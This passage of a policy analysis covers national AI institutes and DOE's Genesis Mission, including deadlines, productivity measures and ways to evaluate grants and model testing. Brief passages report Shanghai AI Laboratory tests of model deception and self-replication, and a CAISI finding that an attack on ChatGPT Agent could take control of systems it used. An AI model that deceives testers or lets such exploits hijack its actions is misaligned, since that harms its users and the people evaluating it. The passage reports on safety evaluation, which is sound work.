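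None of this satisfied the funders immediately. In April 2026 UKRI, Britain's largest public funder of research, published *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, which praised the institute's science but called its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and a new plan by September. The institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, joined in May from HMGCC, a government engineering centre that builds technology for national security.

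By 30 November, reviewers had found "positive progress" on value for money at the Alan Turing Institute, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The institute had survived, but it is too early to say whether its defence research has improved. It has also kept some wider ambitions. Its October job advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offers up to £115,000 for a senior post in its fundamental research directorate.

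That modest verdict came about 16 months after Kyle's letter. Starting a separate defence laboratory might have caused less disruption, but it would have had to compete with the Turing for researchers or duplicate its existing defence centres. The main lesson is that replacing an institution's work, even with a subject that suits it, loses many more projects and staff and much more trust than adding to that work.

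Ministers again created a new body when they wanted to use AI against biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) announces £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, nearly two years of the institute's current budget. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The institute tests models from both companies, among others, so the government will need to keep the credits well separated from the testing.

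### Hosts in Canada, Japan, South Korea and France

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The industry ministry runs it, but much of the research takes place elsewhere. The National Research Council, which dates from 1916, handles projects that the government chooses, and CIFAR, a research charity, funds projects that scientists propose. The council previously housed Canada's codebreaking agency, from 1946 until 1975, when the government moved the agency to the defence ministry.

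Japan put its AI safety institute, which opened in February 2024, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The government founded that agency in 1970 to promote the software industry. The agency later began certifying secure products and collecting reports of software flaws, so AI safety was close to its existing work. Several ministries help steer the institute. Its first products included guides for companies on how to evaluate models and attack them in tests. Writing guides suits a body that works with industry, but it requires far less access to unreleased models than the British tests do.

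South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory that helped develop the country's mobile-phone networks. Parliament passed a general law on AI a month later. Since January 2026, that law has explicitly allowed, but not required, the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, whose duties include analysing risks and developing evaluation methods. This gives the institute a firmer legal basis than Britain's but does not guarantee its survival.

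In January 2025, France formed INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, by linking four existing bodies instead of creating a new legal entity: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a group of experts on digital regulation. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat leads it with the industry ministry. The measurement laboratory dates from 1901, the same year as NIST's forerunner, and had been testing AI systems for more than a decade, so INESIA had specialists from the start. But the four bodies have their own managers and priorities and may find it hard to agree on an urgent test, as may the agencies in CAISI's taskforce.

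### China's state laboratories and academies

Most of China's leading models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The state contributes through older academies and through laboratories founded for this work since 2017. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which opened in 1956 to study automatic control, released a large model for text, images and sound in 2021. Pengcheng Laboratory, founded in Shenzhen in 2018, trained a language model with Huawei in 2021. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, builds open models for general and scientific use.

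The Shanghai laboratory also studies the dangers of AI. In July 2025 its researchers published tests of frontier models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. They found that none crossed the laboratory's "red lines". The results are useful, but the laboratory also develops models, so it has an interest in how strictly people judge models.

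The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, is responsible for compulsory AI assessments. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The main technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The regulator has therefore extended its control of the internet to AI, and its first concern is still what people can read. China has no single equivalent of the British institute. Since February 2025, an association of universities, laboratories and state research centres has represented the country in international work on AI safety, but its members keep their separate roles.

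There is much less evidence about military work. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Meta model for military intelligence. Their paper shows that they built the tool, but not that soldiers used it. The Wall Street Journal found in 2023 that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs nuclear weapons, had repeatedly obtained American chips despite export controls. It is reasonable to infer that the academy uses AI in its research, as American weapons laboratories do, but the purchases alone do not prove it because the chips have many other uses. There is no good public evidence for claims that the civilian laboratories belong to one secret national programme to build superintelligence.

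### Which comparisons are sound

| Host | Founding purpose | AI task | Legal basis | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute, in DSIT | Study the risks of frontier AI (2023) | Test models and research safeguards | Ministerial decision; no statute of its own | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in 2026 |
| Britain: Alan Turing Institute | Data science research (2015) | Research for defence, security and resilience | Independent charity; conditions on public grants | £45 million income in the year to March 2024 |
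| Canada: industry ministry, with the National Research Council and CIFAR | Scientific and industrial research (council, 1916) | Research on AI safety | Government decision; the council has its own statute | C$50 million over five years |
| Japan: Information-technology Promotion Agency | Promote the software industry (1970) | Guides and methods for evaluating AI | Government decision; the agency has its own statute | Within the agency's funding |
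| South Korea: Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Research for the electronics and telecoms industries (1976) | Evaluate risks and develop standards | General AI law, in force since January 2026 | Within state research funding |
| France: INESIA | Varies by member; measurement laboratory founded in 1901 | Coordinate evaluation and security research | Government decision; no new legal entity | Mainly the members' own budgets |
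| China: state laboratories and academies | Varies, from automatic control (1956) to AI itself (2020) | Build models and study risks | Government sponsorship; separate rules on public AI services | No consolidated public figure |

The budgets are hard to compare. Canada's figure covers a whole institute for five years, while the Japanese and French institutes depend partly on staff paid from other budgets. A full American total would include testers at the NSA and the weapons laboratories. The budget gap between Britain's institute and CAISI is still meaningful, because both do similar work on many of the same models and have tested some together. Money and staff probably explain much of the difference in what they can build.

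The British institute's lack of a statute threatens its funding less than it would in Washington, because a British government with a majority can normally get its budget through Parliament, while Congress often rejects a president's requests. But the institute is just as easy to rename or redirect. Kyle changed its name and purpose four months before Howard Lutnick did the same to CAISI, and neither needed a vote.

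The Turing is a poor guide to what would happen at Los Alamos, which has a budget many times larger and a mission that nobody proposes to remove. It is a better guide to what happens when a funder tells researchers to drop subjects they came to study, as the Pentagon did after the Mansfield Amendment. China is the weakest comparison, because its regulator can compel companies to cooperate and outsiders cannot see most of the security work.

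For testing models, whether a government uses an existing body or creates a new one matters less than it seems. Britain's new institute needed GCHQ's experts to build its hardest test, and Japan and South Korea opened new units inside existing agencies. A new unit can hire and set priorities more easily, but much of the knowledge it needs belongs to older institutions, which have to be willing to share it.

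## Judging whether the extension worked

The Exascale Computing Project was easy to judge because its managers set thresholds for success in advance. The Genesis Mission has deadlines and a goal of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade, but no comparable thresholds. Security testing is even harder to judge because the main result of good testing may be that an attack never happens.

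### Who checks the work

| Body | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| DOE, as the laboratories' customer | Nearly everything in a laboratory, including classified work | Change the contractor's fee, extend the contract or find another contractor |
| DOE's inspector general | Department and contractor records, by subpoena if necessary | Publish findings and refer crimes to prosecutors |
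| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agency records, officials and people who receive grants | Report to Congress and recommend changes |
| National Academies | Whatever the agency shows an expert panel | Publish scientific advice |
| Congressional committees | Testimony, documents and closed briefings | Change the law or refuse money |
| The President, through the yearly Genesis report | What the Energy Secretary reports | Change the order or the budget request, or dismiss officials |

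DOE has the most information, but it is also judging its own programme. Its Office of Science has used the same appraisal system for its ten laboratories since fiscal 2006, with eight goals that range from research quality to security, and it publishes the grades. The office's *Brookhaven National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* gives the laboratory an A− for research and a B for its contractor's leadership. These grades are too broad to show whether one AI programme worked, because a laboratory could waste its whole Genesis budget and still get an A− for research.

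The Department of Energy also writes a more detailed plan for each laboratory every year. The *Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia, offered the contractor up to about $3.3 million in fees for fiscal 2025. That is small compared with the laboratory's annual budget of around $200 million, so the contractor probably worries more about keeping the contract than about the fee.

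The laboratories help choose their own targets. At Berkeley Lab, divisions and leaders suggest the next year's "notable outcomes", which DOE then reviews (Berkeley Lab, 2026). It makes sense to involve scientists, who know what is feasible, but this lets the people being graded influence the criteria. Targets can also be set late. A revision to NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for Livermore added outcomes for the second half of the year. AI changes too fast for officials to set every target a year ahead, but a target set in the spring may describe work that is nearly finished. Outsiders cannot always tell, because NNSA removes parts of its assessments before publishing them, as it did with its *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Livermore.

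GAO found in 2019 that the Department of Energy's (DOE's) evaluations contained less about contractors' costs than about the rest of their performance. DOE's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* lists two of the resulting recommendations as still open with GAO in October 2025, although DOE had recorded its own work on them as complete in 2019 and 2020. GAO cannot make an agency carry out its recommendations.

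GAO normally starts a review because a committee asks for one or a law requires it. In February 2026, for example, GAO reported on DOE's clean-energy demonstration projects because the 2021 infrastructure act required a review. It surveyed 45 award recipients. The Genesis Mission has no law of its own, so no clause requires GAO to review it. If Congress passes the bipartisan law that Darío Gil told Axios he wants, it could easily include one.

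The DOE Office of Inspector General works inside the department and can look at a problem without waiting for Congress. Its *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) calls for a comprehensive framework to govern AI across the department. It also criticises NNSA for developing no indicators of success for a $90 million safety-data system. A large AI programme could easily repeat that mistake, and the department has fewer people to prevent it because it lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025.

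The auditors are losing staff too. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the growing AI programme as a priority but requests $77.4 million, down from $90 million. The office had the equivalent of 355 full-time staff in fiscal 2025 and would have 237 in 2027, a third fewer.

The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government, can judge the science itself. Its panels have reviewed NIST's laboratories since 1959. In 2023, a panel requested by Congress warned that NNSA's usual approach to supercomputers would not meet the agency's needs after exascale. Such studies often take more than a year, so some of the evidence on AI will be out of date by the time they finish.

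Congressional committees have the most direct power because they can refuse money, as they did with the 2027 request for an AI office. But they depend heavily on what officials tell them. Zhang reported that when a member of the House Science Committee asked about timing in December 2025, Gil gave no timeframe. Gil did list some measures of success: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. According to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*, DOE was still working out its metrics at the time.

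Everything on Gil's list is a means to scientific results, so a laboratory could do well on all of it and still discover nothing important. The measures are still useful in the early years, because models that nobody uses won't lead to discoveries.

### The order's deadlines

Executive Order 14363 gave DOE six deadlines, counted from 24 November 2025, and gave the White House one that depended on DOE's list of challenges.

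| Deadline | Task | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send the science adviser at least 20 challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February, day 80 | Probably met |
| 30 days after DOE sent its list | The science adviser reviews the list and coordinates a longer one with other agencies | The longer list came out on 22 July, day 240 | Apparently missed |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify computing, storage and network resources | Slides from late March show the main AI computers | Unknown |
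| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more | DOE had funded data work, but no plan appears to be public | Unknown |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review laboratories and factories that AI could help direct | No review appears to be public | Unknown |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate a first working Platform on one challenge | A test vehicle in June and a video in July | Probably met, in a weak form |
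| One year (24 November) | Report to the President | DOE published a fact sheet that day, but no report | Unknown |

The order required DOE to send its first list to the science adviser, not to publish it. DOE's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) appeared 20 days after the deadline, about when one would expect it if the adviser spent some of his 30 days reviewing the list. The longer list seems to have been more than four months late, unless officials counted the February version.

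The best public evidence for the 90-day task is a presentation by the DOE Office of Science (2026) with a timeline for Lux, Equinox, Solstice and older machines. It shows that officials knew what they had, but it is not the inventory the order required, which also had to include storage, networks and companies' resources.

Only the 270-day deadline required a working system. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a summit on 22 July where the audience watched a pre-recorded video after several delays. The video showed a single login for people from different institutions and a gateway where researchers can choose a commercial model without waiting for a purchase. Both would save scientists a lot of tedious administration. But a video cannot show how the system handles hundreds of teams, and some of the audience felt slightly let down.

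NNSA (2026) had already announced a "first tangible demonstration of the platform" in June, a test vehicle called Aires Tide. The weapons laboratories designed it with AI and supercomputers and built it partly by 3D printing. In May, scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah. Aires Tide is better evidence than the video that the deadline was met, because it was a physical vehicle that flew.

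NNSA reports that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Its announcement does not identify the older vehicle used for comparison or give either cost. AI was only one of the new methods, and 3D printing might account for much of the saving. The two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan, were running before the mission existed. The order required DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" a working version, so DOE could have complied even if the attempt had failed.

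The first annual report does not appear to be public. Under section 6 of the order, it should cover the Platform's condition, the laboratories' progress in sharing resources, student involvement, research results, partnerships with companies, and any new powers the mission needs. The results must include "measurable scientific advances", publications and prototypes. The Secretary sends the report to the White House through the science adviser and the budget office, and the order does not require the Secretary to send Congress a copy.

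The public instead got a Department of Energy fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), which counts projects, participating institutions and contributions from partners, and reports that the first of the new AI supercomputers, Lux, is running. DOE had selected most of the teams only four months earlier, so it would be unfair to expect many discoveries yet. But in later years, similar counts would be a poor answer to section 6. DOE could publish the annual report with the sensitive parts removed, as NNSA does with its contractor evaluations.

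### What would doubling productivity mean?

The goal of doubling productivity comes from DOE's launch announcement, not from the order. The announcement, which survives as NETL's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation*, promises to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Gil later applied the goal to the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". DOE does not appear to have published a definition of productivity or a starting figure.

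If *g* is the yearly growth rate, doubling in ten years requires

(1 + *g*)^10 = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 7.2%.

At that steady rate, productivity would be 23% higher after three years and 41% higher after five.

DOE can't reach this goal with its own research alone. It budgeted about $21 billion for research and development in fiscal 2025, roughly 2% of Gil's trillion dollars. Even if AI made that research ten times as productive and nothing else changed, national research productivity would rise by only about 19%. The goal therefore depends on companies and universities adopting methods DOE develops, or on AI helping them regardless of what DOE does.

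The verdict also depends on what one counts.

| Measure | What doubling would mean | Main problem | Earliest useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Twice as many for the same money | AI can help people write more papers without learning more | One to three years |
| Patents | Twice as many for the same money | Some fields produce few, and companies sometimes patent to block rivals | Three to five years |
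| Time to a result | Half the time for a comparable result | Teams may choose problems that suit AI | Months |
| Economic value | Twice the benefit from each dollar of research | Long delays and many other causes | Eight to 15 years |

Papers are the easiest result to count but probably the worst guide to whether the extension worked. By NSF's count, American scientific articles grew by only about 0.7% a year from 2008 to 2018, so growth of 7.2% a year would look like a huge improvement. But AI can now do much of the writing. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who appeared to adopt these models increased the number of papers they posted by a third to more than a half, depending on the preprint site. They also found that polished prose had become a less reliable sign of good work. The country could double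 its output of papers this way without getting any closer to building a fusion plant.

Patents have at least passed an examiner, although many are worthless. They would make biotechnology look productive and particle physics look idle.

Time to a result is closest to what most Genesis projects are trying to improve, but a faster step need not mean a much faster project. If a step takes a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

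1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. Gil told Congress that AI models can be 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Suppose simulation takes 30% of a project and becomes 1,000 times faster. The project as a whole is then only 1.4 times as fast, because people still have to build the apparatus and run the experiments. To double the speed of a project by improving one step, that step must take up at least half the time to begin with. This is a good argument for the automated laboratories, which speed up the experiments as well.

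The economic measure matters most to taxpayers, but the effects of non-defence research on business productivity have been clearest after eight to 15 years, so much of the benefit from work finished in 2035 would arrive in the 2040s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) divided economic growth by the effective number of researchers and found that American research productivity had halved about every 13 years. If that continued, research productivity would fall by about 41% in a decade. Keeping it level would then be a large achievement, although it would count as a complete failure against Gil's goal.

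Since productivity is output divided by cost, it can also rise when scientific output falls. An agency that cuts spending by 15% and produces 10% fewer results raises its productivity by about 6%. DOE should report total results as well as productivity.

Even with an agreed measure, comparing the Genesis teams only with their own past would credit the mission with gains that came from commercial AI models, which improve every few months and are available for scientists everywhere to buy. Suppose that in 2030 the Genesis teams work twice as fast as in 2025, while similar teams outside the programme work 1.6 times as fast. The mission would be responsible for a gain of about 25% (2 ÷ 1.6), not 100%.

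### Comparing near winners with near losers

The economist Sabrina Howell dealt with a similar problem in *Financing Innovation* (2017), a study of DOE research grants to small energy firms. Officials try to choose the best firms, which would probably do better even without a grant, so comparing all the winners with all the losers would not have shown the effect of the grants.

Howell used DOE's confidential rankings of firms that competed for grants from 1983 to 2013. Officials ranked the firms in each competition without knowing how many grants the budget would cover, so a firm just above the cut-off was likely to be much like the firm just below it, except that it got the money. If the firms just above the cut-off did better afterwards, the grant was the most likely reason.

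The first-phase grants, worth up to $150,000, raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. They also made the firm more likely to earn revenue and increased its patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by at least 30%. The second-phase grants, worth up to $1 million, led to slightly more patents but had no clear effect on venture capital. Howell concluded that the first-phase grants helped because they paid for prototypes, which reduced investors' doubts about the technology.

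DOE could study the Genesis applications the same way. The March competition drew more than 5,000 submissions in 21 subject areas, and reviewers assessed the full applications before DOE made its choices. The study would go roughly as follows:

1. DOE keeps the review scores of every team, including the losers.
2. Independent economists publish their methods and measures before they see any results.
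3. They find the cut-off in each subject and compare the teams just above it with those just below it after one, three and five years.
4. Scientists who don't know which teams won judge the quality of the results.

DOE may not have followed the scores exactly, since officials often skip a good proposal to avoid funding two similar ones. Economists can allow for this by comparing teams just above and just below the funding line, then dividing the difference in their results by the difference in the share that got money. Suppose DOE funded 80% of the teams just above the line and 10% of those just below, and the teams above were 14 percentage points more likely to produce a useful model. The estimated effect of an award would be 14 ÷ 0.7, or 20 percentage points.

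Five teams on each side of the line in all 21 subjects would give only 210 teams. Even a simple comparison would then reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, and the full method would need more teams to do the same. Adding the second competition, due in fiscal 2027, would help.

DOE could improve that second competition by drawing lots among proposals that reviewers cannot rank, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does. Winners get both money and access to the Platform, so comparing them with losers would measure the combined effect. If DOE also gave Platform access, without a grant, to some applicants who narrowly lost, economists could estimate the Platform's separate effect.

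This method largely accounts for outside progress, because the losing teams can buy the same commercial models as the winners, but it can't measure benefits to everyone else. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan, 2022) estimates that for every patent produced by recipients of DOE's small-business grants, other people produced three more. If losing teams use data that Genesis winners publish, the gap between winners and losers will shrink even though the programme is working well. The results would also apply mainly to teams near the cut-off, not to the $60 million nuclear project or to the mission as a whole.

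### Judging a test by what did not happen

Nobody can observe the same year both with and without CAISI's tests, and the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the tests worked. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 5% a year and good testing cuts it to 2.5%. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe would be 77% if there were no testing and 88% with it.

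A more useful measure is the number of dangers that testers find and developers then fix. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. OpenAI reported that an attack exploiting them worked about half the time and could have given the attacker control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that the testing was worthwhile, even though the product was already on sale. For each serious finding, CAISI could record whether it came before release, how long the fix took and whether the fix withstood a second attack.

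The number of findings is hard to interpret by itself, since a long list may mean good testers or a bad model. Two teams that test separately can estimate how many flaws they both missed. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the total is roughly *ab*/*c*. Suppose CAISI finds 20 flaws and Britain's AI Security Institute finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same places, as people with similar training tend to do. A developer could check the estimate by secretly planting weaknesses in a test version and seeing how many the teams find.

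Agreement between testers is encouraging only if they worked independently, because two agencies that use the same questions can make the same mistake. When testers disagree, as CAISI and two security firms did over GLM-5.2's hacking ability, they can compare their methods and learn which one missed something. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's assessments of nuclear weapons, and they could do the same with their tests of AI models.

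Testers should also keep a public record of their errors. If CAISI judges a model unable to attack a certain kind of network and outsiders later show that it can, the original test was wrong or incomplete. The British institute set a good example by disclosing the setup error in its Zero Energy test. The record should include false alarms too, since they can delay useful products or lead officials to withdraw them.

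Forecasts would make testers' errors easier to score. A tester might give a 20% chance that somebody will get around a model's safeguards within six months. If *p* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the error is (*p* − *x*)². Here the error would be 0.64 if somebody succeeded and 0.04 if nobody did. The average error over a hundred forecasts would show whether the testers' judgments are reliable, which a single forecast cannot do. Agencies could use this method for common problems such as software attacks. There will never be enough nuclear or biological disasters to score forecasts this way, so for those dangers agencies will have to rely on planted weaknesses and second opinions.

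### Signs of failure

An agency can make a new programme look successful by counting old work, as DOE may have done with some of its first Genesis awards. A relabelled project may still benefit from new computers or partners, but DOE should not credit the mission with all of the project's results. If DOE published when each project was first funded and what its Genesis award changed, readers could distinguish the mission's contribution from earlier work.

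Goals can also shift. In November 2026, Wilkinson described goals that had grown over the year to include quantum aims. Some change is healthy, but replacing a hard target with an easy one is a bad sign. For the electricity grid, DOE originally set numerical targets for faster decisions, lower costs and better reliability. In its anniversary fact sheet, DOE highlights GridFM 2.0, a Brookhaven-led project that will simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. That would be impressive, but electricity customers will benefit only if grid operators make better decisions as a result. DOE should keep reporting on the original targets.

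The order has no end date. Gil now calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor", which is more definite than his answer to Congress a year earlier, but by 2035 the country will have had at least one new president and probably several new energy secretaries. Congress could require reviews after three and five years, against pass marks that officials set beforehand, and let funding lapse for any challenge that fails. Such reviews would be easier if DOE took IFP's advice and cut the number of goals. DOE does not appear to have announced solving or abandoning any of its challenges yet.
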